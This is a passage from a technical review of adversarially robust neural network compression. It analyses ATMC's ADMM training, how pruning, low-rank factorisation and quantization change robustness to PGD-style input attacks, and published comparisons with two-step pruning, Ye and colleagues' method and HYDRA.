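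Wang, Yin and Zeng (2015), in *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*, proved that ADMM converges to a stationary point for a large class of non-convex problems if ρ is large enough. The first block of variables can have almost any hard constraint, but the last block updated before u must have a smooth objective. In ATMC both copies have hard constraints, so neither can be that last block.

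Huang, Singhania and colleagues (2020), in *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Quantization*, studied a case closer to ATMC's, where a free copy of the weights is paired with a copy that must lie in a finite set, such as all weights being −1 or 1. They proved that if ρ is above 2L, where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change, the method never ends at a worse point than it started from. Under the same condition, any point it converges to is stationary, meaning that a gradient step of size 1/ρ, followed by projection, returns the same point.

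The strength of this guarantee depends on ρ. Suppose a weight is at −1 and the loss falls at a rate of 0.3 as the weight moves towards 1. With ρ = 0.2, the test step has length 1.5 and reaches 0.5, which rounds to 1, so −1 is not stationary. With ρ = 1, the step reaches −0.7, which rounds back to −1, so −1 passes the test even if the loss is much lower at 1. A larger ρ therefore makes the method more stable, but the method can stop at worse points.

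Unlike the problem of Huang and colleagues, ATMC has a θ that is not free, levels that move, and, for a ReLU network, a loss under attack whose gradient jumps in places. Their theorem also requires a nearly exact update of the free copy. With ρ = 6L, for example, the remaining error may be at most a tenth of the gap between the copies and at most a tenth of the distance the free copy has just moved. In practice, they trained for five epochs per update on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, whereas ATMC's loop takes one step on one batch.

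The attack adds another approximation, because PGD may miss the worst altered image, and the gradient step then lowers the loss at a less harmful one. PGD also attacks the network with weights θ, but the device will run a quantized network whose worst inputs may be different.

ADMM can fail to converge at all. In *Sparsity-Aware Sensor Collaboration for Linear Coherent Estimation* (2014), a study of which sensors in a network should share their measurements, it did not converge on one problem because its two subproblems produced zeros in different places. The slow version of the six-weight example has the same mismatch in round 2, when θ has three non-zeros and θ′ has two. The sensor study replaced the non-convex constraint with a convex approximation, for which convergence is guaranteed. Replacing the constraint in ATMC would not give the same guarantee, because the network's loss would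 still not be convex.

### Which copy becomes the network

If the copies still differ when training stops, neither is guaranteed to satisfy both constraints. θ has at most k non-zero weights, but they may all have different values. θ′ has few distinct values, but it may have more than k non-zero weights because θ + u can be non-zero where θ is zero.

Quantizing θ once more fixes this. With zero fixed as one of the levels, k-means leaves every zero of θ at zero, so the result meets both limits. It need not be the nearest point that does, and it is not exactly the network that training optimised. Yang and colleagues finish this way, rounding their sparse copy to the bit widths of the quantized one. Their released code also includes a separate program for fine-tuning the compressed network.

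Gui and colleagues are less explicit. Their published algorithm returns θ without a final rounding step. The usage instructions for their code give the last stage's output a file name ending in "8bit", but don't explain how the program produces the saved weights. Anyone using the code can check the weights by counting the different non-zero values in each saved matrix. If any matrix has more than 256, the file doesn't yet meet the 8-bit limit, and any accuracy measured on it is for a larger network than the one reported.

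The damage from rounding at the end ranges from none to total, depending on how far the weights have to move. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without any limit on its weights, then rounded every weight to −1 or 1. Accuracy fell from 93.06% to 9.86%, which is about chance. The damage should be far smaller with 256 levels per matrix and two copies of the weights that nearly agree, but only a measurement on the rounded network can confirm this.

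### What to watch during training

The most direct sign of whether the copies are converging is the gap between them, measured as the average of (θ − θ′)² or relative to the size of the weights. In the MNIST experiments of Yang and colleagues, the gap usually grew at first and then shrank, so an early rise is not a concern. In those experiments, ρ = 0.05 was enough to bring the gap close to zero. If the gap levels off above zero, or u keeps growing, the copies are not converging. Counting the positions where only one copy is zero also helps, because an average over millions of weights can hide a few large disagreements.

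A lower training loss on θ doesn't always mean a better quantized network. Yang and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.5, and smaller values gave a lower loss before quantization. After quantization, the smallest ρ was no longer the best, because it had let the sparse copy drift too far from any quantized network. The right value also varies between networks. They report using ρ = 0.05 for all experiments, but their example commands use 0.001 for AlexNet on ImageNet. Gui and colleagues don't list the value they used for ATMC.

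The most important figure is therefore attacked accuracy after projection. At regular intervals, the trainer can quantize a temporary copy of θ and attack that copy on images held out from both training and testing. The trainer has to generate new altered images for this attack, because those made for θ may not be the worst ones for the quantized copy. If attacked accuracy is much lower for the quantized copy than for θ, a larger ρ, more training time or more quantization levels may help.

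The budgets can also be tightened gradually. Yang and colleagues' AlexNet example starts with budgets of 12% of the weights and 6 bits, continues from that result with 10% and 5 bits, and then goes to 8% and 4 bits. Each run lasts 90 epochs, and 60 epochs of fine-tuning follow. So Qu and colleagues don't count the method as one-shot.

### What the training costs

ATMC takes several times as long to train as pruning without a defence, and about as long as other compression methods that use adversarial training. Most of the extra time goes to the attack. Each of the seven attack steps needs a forward and backward pass, and the weight update needs another. Each batch therefore takes eight passes instead of one, or 17 on MNIST.

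Gui and colleagues trained ATMC for 50 epochs on MNIST, 80 on SVHN and 150 on each of the CIFAR sets. The four-stage example in their code runs for 750 epochs, 350 of them in the UV + C form. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, those 750 epochs take 300 million passes, at eight passes per image per epoch. They ran their experiments on one machine with two consumer graphics cards, both GTX 1080s.

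### Two simpler solvers

Projected gradient descent needs only one copy of the weights and works well for pruning. With b = 32, the limit on values has practically no effect, so θ′ equals θ + u, u stays at zero, and the penalty vanishes. ATMC's loop is then projected gradient descent, so results for 32-bit ATMC are not evidence for ADMM.

With quantization, this solver can leave weights stuck at their current values. If the allowed values are −1 and 1, a weight at −1 has to move by more than 1 in a single step, or the projection returns it to −1. Small steps in the same direction never add up, because the projection undoes each one.

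Straight-through training solves this by keeping a full-precision weight w in the background:

> w ← w − γ · gradient of the loss at the quantized version of w

Small steps accumulate in w until the quantized weights change. The method computes the gradient at the quantized weights but applies the update to w, as if rounding had no effect, so it is a heuristic. Its advantage in adversarial training would be that PGD attacks the quantized network itself.

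Huang and colleagues compared these solvers on networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, without adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy. Of the runs shown, only the single final projection started from a trained network.

| Solver | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the weights | 98.87% | 93.06% |
| Train without a limit, project once at the end | 74.92% | 9.86% |
| Projected gradient descent | 92.73% | 63.53% |
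| ADMM | 98.21% | 82.74% |
| ADMM, updating a random part of the quantized copy | 97.78% | 84.87% |
| ADMM, moving only part of the way to the nearest level | 98.21% | 84.72% |
| Straight-through (BinaryConnect) | 98.71% | not compared |

ADMM clearly beat projected gradient descent on both datasets, by 19 points on CIFAR-10. Straight-through training was half a point better than ADMM on MNIST, where there was little room for difference. Starting from a trained network, as ATMC does, improved ADMM further and brought it close to full precision on CIFAR-10. Binary weights are the hardest case for projected gradient descent, so the comparison supports using ADMM or straight-through training when there are few bits. At 8 bits the choice of solver probably matters less, because 256 adjustable levels leave much smaller steps between values. These results are clean accuracies, so they don't show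 which solver gives the most robust network.

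## How pruning, factorisation and quantization each affect robustness

ATMC limits how many weights a network keeps and how many distinct values they take, but neither limit controls how much the output changes when the input does. Two networks can meet the same limits k and b and still differ greatly in robustness, depending on the positions and sizes of the remaining weights. Pruning, factorisation and quantization affect robustness in different ways.

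### How much a layer can amplify a change

The Lipschitz constant of a network g is the most its output can move per unit of change in its input:

> L = the maximum over all pairs x, x′ of [ size of g(x) − g(x′) ] / [ size of x − x′ ]

If "size" means the largest change in any single number, as in the ε-ball, an allowed change moves each class score by at most Lε. The margin is the difference between two scores, and both can move, so it falls by at most 2Lε. With L = 10 and ε = 8/255, this limit is 0.63, so any correctly classified image with a larger margin is safe. A large L matters only relative to the margins, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles both L and the margins without changing any prediction.

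Computing L exactly is NP-hard, but the constant of a single layer is easy to find. For changes measured by their largest entry (the L∞ norm), it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the layer's weight matrix. For changes measured by straight-line length (the L2 norm), it is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never enlarges a change, so multiplying the constants of all layers gives an upper limit on L.

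The three matrices below have the same energy, meaning the sum of their squared weights.

| Matrix | Row 1 | Row 2 | Energy | Largest row sum | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 50 | 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Uneven | 7, 0 | 0, 1 | 50 | 7 | 7 and 1 |
| Second neuron removed | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 50 | 10 | 7.07 and 0 |

An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can change each output of the even matrix by at most 0.5. With the third matrix, the attacker can change the first output by 1.0, because both input changes affect the same neuron.

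### Why a few dominant rows or directions help an attacker

Removing neurons is easy when a few rows hold most of the weight, and factorisation is easy when a few singular values do. Barsbey and colleagues proved bounds that link this kind of concentration to the two layer norms. Take an h × h matrix W with r dominant singular values. Let e be the share of the singular values' total that lies outside the dominant ones, and let s be the spread among them, so that the r-th is (1 − s) times the largest. ‖W‖ is the square root of the energy. Then

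> largest singular value ≤ (1 − e)/(1 − s) × √h / r × ‖W‖

The bound for row sums has the same form, with r, e and s now describing the rows:

> largest row sum ≤ (1 − e)/(1 − s) × ( √(hq) + ht ) / r × ‖W‖

Here q is the number of dominant weights in each row, and t is the relative length of the rest of the row. Both bounds rise when fewer terms dominate, when those terms make up more of the total, or when they are less equal. For the three matrices in the table, the first bound is 5, 8.75 and 10 (with r = 2, 1 and 1), while the true values are 5, 7 and 7.07.

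Barsbey and colleagues also derived lower limits, because a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the norm is higher. In the simplest case, where only r singular values are non-zero, the largest is at least ‖W‖/√r. If a layer's rank falls from 100 to 4 and ‖W‖ stays the same, this lower limit rises fivefold.

The condition about energy matters because removing a row cannot raise any other row's sum, and cutting off small singular values leaves the largest unchanged. The norms grow when training enlarges the remaining weights to recover accuracy, or when a penalty concentrates the energy in a few rows from the start.

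The attacker's advantage is easiest to see in the first layer. If the attacker adds a change a to the image, the layer's output changes by

> Wa = σ₁ (v₁ · a) u₁ + σ₂ (v₂ · a) u₂ + …

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, each v is an input direction and each u the matching output direction. When σ₁ is much larger than the rest, the best use of a small budget is to point a along v₁. Barsbey and colleagues checked this on small CIFAR-10 networks. Attacks on the ordinary network used all of the 20 leading directions, while attacks on the compressible one concentrated on a few. In one example PGD settled on such a direction by its sixth step. An attack that sees only the network's scores also found one, after about 200 steps.

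A change that one layer amplifies does damage only if the next layer passes it on. If the first layer's output direction u₁ is at right angles to every strong input direction of the next, the change mostly disappears. Multiplying the layers' norms ignores this and gives a worst-case bound, so Barsbey and colleagues added a correction for how well the layers line up. The corrected bound was still about ten times the measured gap between loss under attack and clean loss, but the two had a correlation of 0.947 across digit classifiers of different ranks. The bound can help compare versions of a network, but it is too loose to predict the loss of any one of them.

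In several of the experiments, accuracy under attack fell as the weights became more concentrated, even though rescaling after every training step kept each layer's energy fixed. The drop was therefore not simply due to larger weights. In another comparison, larger weights and concentration both made the network easier to attack one image at a time, but only concentration made it vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, where a single change fools the network on many images. This is what one would expect if all images share the same few weak directions.

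Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, using PGD at 8/255 to perturb half the images in each batch. This raised accuracy under attack overall, but that accuracy still declined as the penalty that concentrates the weights grew stronger. Tests on ResNet18 with other attacks, including AutoAttack, showed the same pattern.

They then removed filters from two of these adversarially trained networks, one trained with the penalty and one without. Before pruning, the network without the penalty was more accurate on both clean and attacked inputs. As they removed more filters, its accuracy on both fell much faster, and the penalised network overtook it. No pruned version of the penalised network matched the unpruned network trained without the penalty. A designer who plans to remove many filters may therefore still want the penalty, but it would reduce robustness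 if only a few are removed.

Penalizing differences among the norms of the largest 5% of filters in each layer reduced the damage, because it lowers s without making the layer harder to prune. Pruning each layer until the removed filters held a set share of its total norm, instead of removing the same percentage from every layer, also helped. Two existing pruning methods, HARP and grouped kernel pruning, also produced lower row sums than their baselines, although neither was designed to. ATMC has no term for norms. Only its loss under attack discourages large ones, and measuring them requires computing UV + C first.

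### Factorisation with a controlled spectrum

If uneven singular values are the problem, training can keep them even. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti et al., 2023) measures unevenness by the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. If a layer's condition number is 3, a 1% change in its input should change its output by about 3% at most. The product of the layers' condition numbers and a factor for the activation functions gives an upper limit for the whole network.

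When they trained LeNet5, a small digit classifier, with 80% of its parameters removed by factorisation, the condition numbers of its layers rose far above those of the full network. They attribute this to a few singular values growing very large to make up for the missing parameters. Their method writes each layer as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the layer's singular values are those of the small r × r matrix S. After each update, the method moves these values back into a narrow band from c − d to c + d, so the condition number never exceeds (c + d)/(c − d).

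RobustDLRT, which Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) introduced in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, replaces the fixed band with a penalty:

> R(S) = ‖ SᵀS − a²I ‖, where a² is the average squared singular value of S

The penalty is zero exactly when all singular values are equal, and calculating it takes little compute because S is small. The method also sets the rank automatically. At each step it doubles the rank by adding the directions in which the loss falls fastest, trains S, and then drops the smallest singular values.

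The table shows results on 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes of land use. VGG16 is a convolutional network and ViT a vision transformer.

| Network | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | One-step attack, ε = 0.1 | One-step attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, full | 0% | 94.40% | 76.40% | 54.96% |
| VGG16, low-rank | 95.30% | 93.92% | 72.41% | 43.39% |
| VGG16, low-rank with penalty | 95.84% | 94.61% | 78.68% | 53.30% |
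| VGG16, full with penalty | 0% | 92.51% | 86.32% | 68.01% |
| ViT, full | 0% | 96.72% | 92.18% | 89.71% |
| ViT, low-rank | 86.7% | 96.38% | 82.10% | 62.45% |
| ViT, low-rank with penalty | 87.9% | 96.41% | 85.67% | 69.94% |

The penalty recovered most of the robustness that VGG16 had lost in low-rank training, with over 94% of the parameters removed. It helped the transformer less, leaving it 20 points below the full network at ε = 0.3. The fourth row also weakens the claim that compression does not reduce robustness. The compressed VGG16 matched only a full network trained without this kind of penalty. When the full network is trained with one, it beats the compressed network by 8 points at ε = 0.1 and by 15 at ε = 0.3, because an even spectrum improves robustness at any size.

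The attacks were weak. The one in the table takes a single step, which changes the pixel value with the steepest gradient by ε and every other value by proportionally less. The other two, Jitter and Mixup, take five steps. Schotthöfer and colleagues did not test with PGD or AutoAttack and did not use adversarial training. They also report results at the best penalty strength for each attack separately, so a single network may not achieve all the reported figures.

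Their own results show that such tests can greatly overstate robustness. With the same penalty strength, the compressed VGG16 had 81.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Mixup at ε = 0.75, but only 32.77% under the one-step attack at ε = 0.3. Every change allowed at 0.3 is also allowed at 0.75, so true robust accuracy at 0.75 cannot be above 32.77%, and the Mixup figure is at least 48 points too high. For comparison, Barsbey and colleagues used a stronger version of PGD to attack a vision transformer trained without altered images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

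Schotthöfer and colleagues also compared their method with that of Savostianova and colleagues, using the one-step attack from the earlier work. At the largest ε, the full VGG16 was 53.71% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attack. The earlier method reached 50.17% accuracy with half the parameters removed and 36.66% with 80% removed, while RobustDLRT reached 54.15% with 94% removed. The earlier method's figures come from another paper's training runs, so small differences mean little, but its drop in accuracy between 50% and 80% removal is large.

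The condition number also doesn't show when a direction has been lost. The first and third matrices in the 2 × 2 table both have a condition number of 1 because the measure ignores singular values of zero, but the third matrix maps one direction to zero. An image that lies mostly in that direction produces almost no output, while an attacker can put the entire change into the remaining direction. Controlling the spectrum makes the remaining directions equally strong, but it can't restore the ones that factorisation removed.

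### Pruning single weights

Unstructured pruning can have the opposite effect to removing neurons, at least against attackers who may change every pixel a little. Such an attacker gains from every non-zero weight in a row. A row with weights 3 and 4 and a row with weights 5 and 0 both have an energy of 25, but their sums are 7 and 5. Putting the same energy into fewer weights therefore lowers the row sum. In the second bound above, this corresponds to a smaller q.

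Barsbey and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on single weights to networks whose rows they had already made uneven. Against L∞ attacks, the penalty could offset the harm from the uneven rows. It did not help in the same way against L2 attacks on networks with uneven singular values, where the bound does not contain q. The gain from scattered zeros therefore depends on the threat model.

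The effect of pruning on robustness also depends on how many weights are left. A review by Pavlitska and colleagues describes experiments by Guo and colleagues (2018), who pruned networks without adversarial training and found them more robust than the originals up to a certain sparsity, after which robustness fell. Those experiments did not include PGD. The review also covers unpublished 2018 work by Wang and colleagues that did use PGD for training. In that work, a network that had lost fewer than half its weights was slightly more accurate and more robust than the original.

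*Lipschitz constant meets condition number* (Feng et al., 2025) gives an explanation of the harm from extreme sparsity similar to the one for low-rank networks. As Barsbey and colleagues summarise it, moderate sparsity can help, but excessive sparsity makes the weight matrices ill-conditioned. Simple counting shows how this could happen. A filter that covers 3 × 3 positions in 64 channels has 576 weights. If pruning keeps 0.5% of the weights, a filter keeps about three on average, and if the positions were random, about 6% of filters would keep none. Unstructured pruning then removes whole neurons, which gives the layer the uneven rows that help an attacker.

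None of these experiments gives a sparsity threshold that applies to other networks. The safest way to find the threshold for a given network is to raise its sparsity in stages and measure accuracy under attack at each stage, because clean accuracy may not fall until the sparsity is higher.

### Quantization can absorb a change or amplify it

ATMC quantizes only the weights, which stay fixed when the input changes, so rounding them cannot remove an adversarial perturbation. It does change the weight matrices. With 256 evenly spaced levels between −1 and 1, each weight moves by at most 0.004, and the sum of a row with 100 non-zero weights grows by at most 0.4. With four levels, that sum can grow by up to 33. Errors in different weights usually cancel in part, but using fewer bits clearly increases the risk of larger norms.

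Some devices also round the activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, and these do depend on the input. Suppose the levels are one unit apart. If an attack raises an activation from 2.1 to 2.3, both values round to 2 and the change disappears. If it raises one from 2.4 to 2.6, the rounded value goes from 2 to 3, so a change of 0.2 becomes a change of 1. For an activation at a random position, the change disappears four times in five and becomes 1 once in five, so the average change is still 0.2. Rounding makes changes rarer and larger, and an attacker can look for an input that pushes many activations across a threshold together. If the next layer has a large norm, it enlarges these jumps and more activations cross a threshold.

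According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2019) found that conventional activation quantization was not robust in image classifiers, and that robustness got worse when they applied to hidden layers the kind of rounding others use on input images. Their method, defensive quantization, adds a penalty during training that keeps the layers' Lipschitz constants low. A small change to the input then stays small as it moves through the network, and rounding removes it more often. Their quantized networks were more robust than the full-precision versions and more accurate on unaltered images.

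Other early results are mixed. Pavlitska and colleagues found both gains and losses in robustness from quantization without adversarial training, and mostly gains with it. Rakin and colleagues (2018), for example, reduced activations to between one and three bits during adversarial training and reported higher robustness, including against PGD. Some of these gains may be illusory, because rounding can hide the gradients an attack follows. Gorsline and colleagues (2019) rounded only the weights of a small digit classifier and found no effect on robustness once the attack was strong enough.

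Barsbey and colleagues recommend combining moderate pruning or factorisation with quantization or distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, rather than using extreme pruning or factorisation. This is a reasonable inference from their theory, since quantization to many levels need not concentrate the weights, but they did not test it and leave quantization to future work. The arithmetic gives little reason to expect serious harm from quantizing only the weights to 8 bits. Low-bit activations are riskier, and using them calls for controlling the norms and testing the quantized network.

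### Does robustness need many weights?

The best-known theoretical argument that it does comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose a network with p parameters of reasonable size fits n noisy training examples, each with d input values, more closely than the noise should allow. Under broad conditions on the data, its L2 Lipschitz constant is then at least about

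> √( nd / p )

up to constants and logarithmic factors. On CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Pruning a ResNet34 from 21.3 million weights to 0.5% of them raises this minimum from about 2.7 to 38, a factor of 14.

The result is a lower limit on sensitivity, so a large network may still not be robust. A small network could be robust if it does not fit the noisy examples, because the limit then does not apply. A high global constant can also come from inputs that look nothing like real images. The law is a reason to be suspicious of extreme compression, but it does not give the number of weights a particular task needs.

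Experiments suggest that a network needs some of its capacity only during training. Mądry and colleagues' small digit classifiers failed when trained against PGD from scratch. But Pavlitska and colleagues cite Ye and colleagues (2019) and Sehwag and colleagues (2020), who found that networks pruned from larger ones were much more robust than compact networks of similar size. Robustness therefore seems to depend on more than the final number of weights. This is probably because a large network makes robust weights easier to find, while fewer weights are enough to store the result. The number of weights also doesn't measure how evenly they are spread, and networks of identical size differed widely in the experiments on concentration.

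### Low-rank language models

Attackers of language models change words or letters instead of pixel values. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) factorised LLaMA-2 13B and compared its accuracy on ordinary and altered sentences. The model had to judge whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative (SST-2), whether two questions meant the same thing (QQP) and whether one sentence followed from another (MNLI). The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The percentage after each method is the share of the sum of the singular values that it kept.

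| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 18.78 | 37.51 | 6.80 |
| SVD, 50% | 19.62 | 9.94 | −3.24 |
| BASEL, 50% | 13.46 | 11.21 | 6.37 |
| FWSVD, 50% | 30.16 | 13.59 | 22.90 |
| SVD, 30% | −3.53 | 1.64 | 13.40 |

Asante and colleagues conclude that factorisation generally improves robustness. Among the nine compressed versions, the drop became smaller in all nine on QQP and in seven on SST-2, but it grew in six on MNLI. They attribute the improvements to the condition number, which falls when a method cuts off the smallest singular values. Savostianova and colleagues saw the condition number rise, but in networks they trained at low rank, where the remaining singular values were free to grow. Cutting alone leaves the largest singular value unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the most a layer can amplify a change in its input.

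A model can also have a smaller drop but lower accuracy under attack. One that guesses and scores 50% with and without the attack has no drop, but it is less accurate under attack than one that falls from 90% to 60%. Asante and colleagues don't list the accuracies behind the drops, and their other results suggest that compression had damaged the models. On a separate test of moral judgement without examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 52.92% to 12.84% with SVD at 50% and to 5.01% at 30%. For Qwen-2.5 7B, a smaller model from another developer, SVD at 50% reduced the drop on QQP from 63.4 points to 0.02, but a model whose answers no longer depended on the content of the questions would also show almost no drop.

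## Does joint training beat doing the steps in turn?

The simplest alternative to ATMC is to train a large network against PGD, remove its smallest weights and then retrain the rest. Gui and colleagues found that ATMC was a few percentage points more accurate under attack with the same number of weights. Most of that gain came from pruning during training, not from factorisation or quantization. HYDRA, a later method that works in separate steps, still beat an ADMM method that prunes during training, so the order of the steps may matter less than the criterion for choosing which weights to keep.

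### ATMC and its baselines

The experiments used a LeNet with 430,000 weights on MNIST, a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a WideResNet with 11 million weights on SVHN. Since no existing method had the same goal, Gui and colleagues built their own baselines:

| Baseline | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Pruning without defence | Train normally, keep the largest weights, retrain them normally |
| Dense adversarial training | Train against PGD and don't compress |
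| Two-step pruning | Train against PGD, keep the largest weights, retrain them against PGD with the zeros fixed |
| Two-step low rank | The same, with factorisation in place of pruning |
| Joint pruning | Start from the PGD-trained network and continue training against PGD, projecting onto the limit on non-zeros |

The last baseline, adversarial ℓ0 pruning, has the same objective as ATMC and a limit on non-zeros. Unlike ATMC, it stores each weight matrix directly instead of as UV + C, and it doesn't quantize.

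Joint pruning and 32-bit ATMC both gave better combinations of size, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack than the two-step baselines. ATMC's lead over joint pruning was clearest for the smallest networks. With a small fraction of the weights, ATMC came close to dense adversarial training on both kinds of accuracy. Gui and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks trained at an ε of four pixel levels against four attacks: PGD at two levels, PGD at eight levels, a one-step attack, and WRM, which penalises large changes instead of forbidding them. 32-bit ATMC beat two-step pruning at every size in all four tests.

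They also noticed that the gap between clean and attacked accuracy was smaller for ATMC's networks than for uncompressed ones, and suggested that compression might act as a useful regulariser. The gap can also shrink because clean accuracy falls. When they trained and tested at eight levels, the gap was 27 points with 0.5% of the weights and 21 points with 0.1%, but the smaller network was less accurate with and without an attack.

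### The reviewer's objection

A conference reviewer of the paper by Gui and colleagues was not convinced that joint optimisation was significantly better than adversarial training followed by compression. The reviewer wrote that ATMC's performance in the plots was "almost the same as the two step approach". Gui and colleagues replied with figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table combines these with results from the paper's appendix. All figures are accuracies under PGD attack.

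| Kept fraction | Two-step pruning | Joint pruning | ATMC, 32 bits | ATMC, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.83% | not given | 50.28% | 48.60% |
| 0.5% | 45.69% | 48.13% | 48.75% | 48.10% |
| 0.3% | 42.47% | 45.59% | 46.45% | 44.86% |
| 0.1% | 33.98% | 35.32% | 36.08% | 35.29% |

ATMC at 32 bits is consistently but only slightly more accurate than two-step pruning. Its accuracy under attack is 1.5 to 4 points higher, and its clean accuracy is also higher, for example 75.69% against 72.96% at a kept fraction of 0.5%.

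Joint pruning alone accounts for between 64% and 80% of the lead in the three rows that include it. ATMC adds another 0.6 to 0.9 points. The authors said in their reply that this advantage must come from the new way of writing the weights, because the two methods are otherwise essentially the same. The advantage is hard to distinguish from chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a point, and a second training run could differ by more. The tables give one figure per method, without a spread.

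Heavier compression gave clearer differences on other networks. For a ResNet101 on CIFAR-10 with 0.08% of its weights, Gui and colleagues report an attacked accuracy of 32.54% for two-step pruning, 40.24% for joint pruning and 43.47% for ATMC. At 0.5% the three figures were 59.64%, 61.24% and 62.19%. However, the joint pruning figures in the published appendix are identical to the ATMC figures in the earlier reply to the reviewers. ATMC leads two-step pruning in both versions, but its lead over joint pruning on this network depends on which version is right.

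Training against WRM instead of PGD gave a similar pattern. 32-bit ATMC led two-step pruning by only 0.6 points (83.31% to 82.71%) when 10% of the weights were kept, but by 3.6 points when 0.1% were kept. A designer who needs only a tenfold reduction would therefore gain little from ATMC.

Another reviewer asked whether the networks could resist 20 or more attack steps, since the usual CIFAR-10 test had only seven. The reply reported that 32-bit ATMC, attacked with 40 steps of PGD, had accuracies of 64.35%, 62.44% and 51.72% at kept fractions of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. These are much higher than the figures in the table, which suggests that they are for the default ε of four levels. The reply also said that ATMC still beat the baselines in this test, but did not give their figures.

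### Quantizing during training or afterwards

The 8-bit results support ATMC more strongly if storage is the limit. If we count positions and full lists of values as before, ATMC's 8-bit network with 0.5% of its weights takes about 2.8 million bits, and a 32-bit network from two-step pruning with 0.3% takes about 2.7 million. ATMC's accuracy under attack is 48.10%, compared with 42.47% for the two-step network.

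But one could also quantize the two-step network after training. Gui and colleagues didn't report this for two-step pruning, but they did quantize two other kinds of network after training, both on SVHN. In the first test, they quantized networks from joint pruning to 8 bits. At a kept fraction of 1%, attacked accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with 8-bit ATMC, and clean accuracy was 0.6 points lower. The gaps were 2.1 and 0.4 points at a kept fraction of 0.5%, and 8.1 and 11.3 points at 0.1%.

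In the second test, they trained ATMC at 32 bits and then rounded its weights to evenly spaced 8-bit levels:

| SVHN | Clean, 1% kept | Attacked, 1% kept | Clean, 0.1% kept | Attacked, 0.1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized during training | 93.36% | 69.54% | 77.49% | 40.28% |
| Quantized afterwards | 93.11% | 68.55% | 72.39% | 35.33% |

Compared with quantizing after training, joint quantization gained one point of attacked accuracy with 1% of the weights kept and five points with 0.1%. But ATMC also chooses its own quantization levels, while the later quantization used evenly spaced ones. Even spacing wastes levels on a heavily pruned matrix, because pruning removes the weights near zero and leaves a gap there. Clustering the weights after training, using ATMC's k-means procedure, would separate the two effects. Without that test, it's unclear how much of the five points is due to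 joint training.

### Pruning a large network or training a small one

In the same year, *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) separately used ADMM to do pruning and adversarial training jointly, but did not include factorisation or quantization. In its version of ADMM, one copy of the weights is free and the other has to be sparse. Depending on the projection used for the sparse copy, pruning keeps the largest single weights, the largest filters, or the largest "columns" (weights at the same place in every filter of a layer). Every layer has to keep the same fraction.

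Ye and colleagues' main experiments compare pruning a large network with training a small one from the start, which is a different comparison from the one ATMC's reviewer asked about. For ordinary training, Liu and colleagues had found that training the small network from the start was no worse than pruning whole filters from a large one. Ye and colleagues tested this claim under adversarial training by pruning wide networks to the same shape as narrow ones. The table shows their results for ResNets on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under attack second. Width 16 is a full ResNet18, and the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width.

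| Final width | Trained from scratch | Pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.17% / 37.99% |
| 2 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 71.80% / 42.86% |
| 4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
| 8 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |
| 16 | 82.71% / 49.31% | not pruned |

Pruning was better at every width, raising attacked accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The difference was far larger on MNIST. When trained from scratch, the two narrowest networks had 11.35% accuracy with and without an attack, the same as always predicting "1". Pruning a network of width 8 to width 1 gave 97.31% clean and 92.16% attacked accuracy.

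Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of initialising the narrowest network, with ten runs each. Almost all runs got stuck at 11.35% accuracy, and the few that succeeded were much less accurate than the pruned network. They also tested a version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a small part of a large network can train well alone if it keeps its original starting weights. Using starting weights from a wider network never made the network of width 1 train successfully. It worked at width 2 when the weights came from a network of width 8, but not from one of width 4 or 16.

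These results are good evidence for starting with a large network. They don't show that pruning has to happen during adversarial training, since two-step pruning also starts with a large network. The accuracies may all be slightly too high, because Ye and colleagues chose which version of each network to report by its loss on the test images.

The comparison of pruning types agrees with the theory about scattered zeros. On both VGG16 and ResNet18, removing single weights preserved the most accuracy on clean and attacked inputs, and removing whole filters preserved the least. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra restriction that filter pruning places on which weights can be removed. They also found that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights close to zero than ordinarily trained networks, so fewer weights can be removed without harm.

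### Learning which weights to keep

Two-step pruning, ATMC and the method of Ye and colleagues all use magnitude to decide which weights to keep. A small weight may nevertheless be important for robustness. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the loss under attack make the choice, in three separate steps:

1. Train the full network against attacks.
2. Freeze its weights, give each one an importance score and train only the scores. For each batch, the network uses the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value and sets the others to zero. The update changes all the scores, including those of weights that are switched off.
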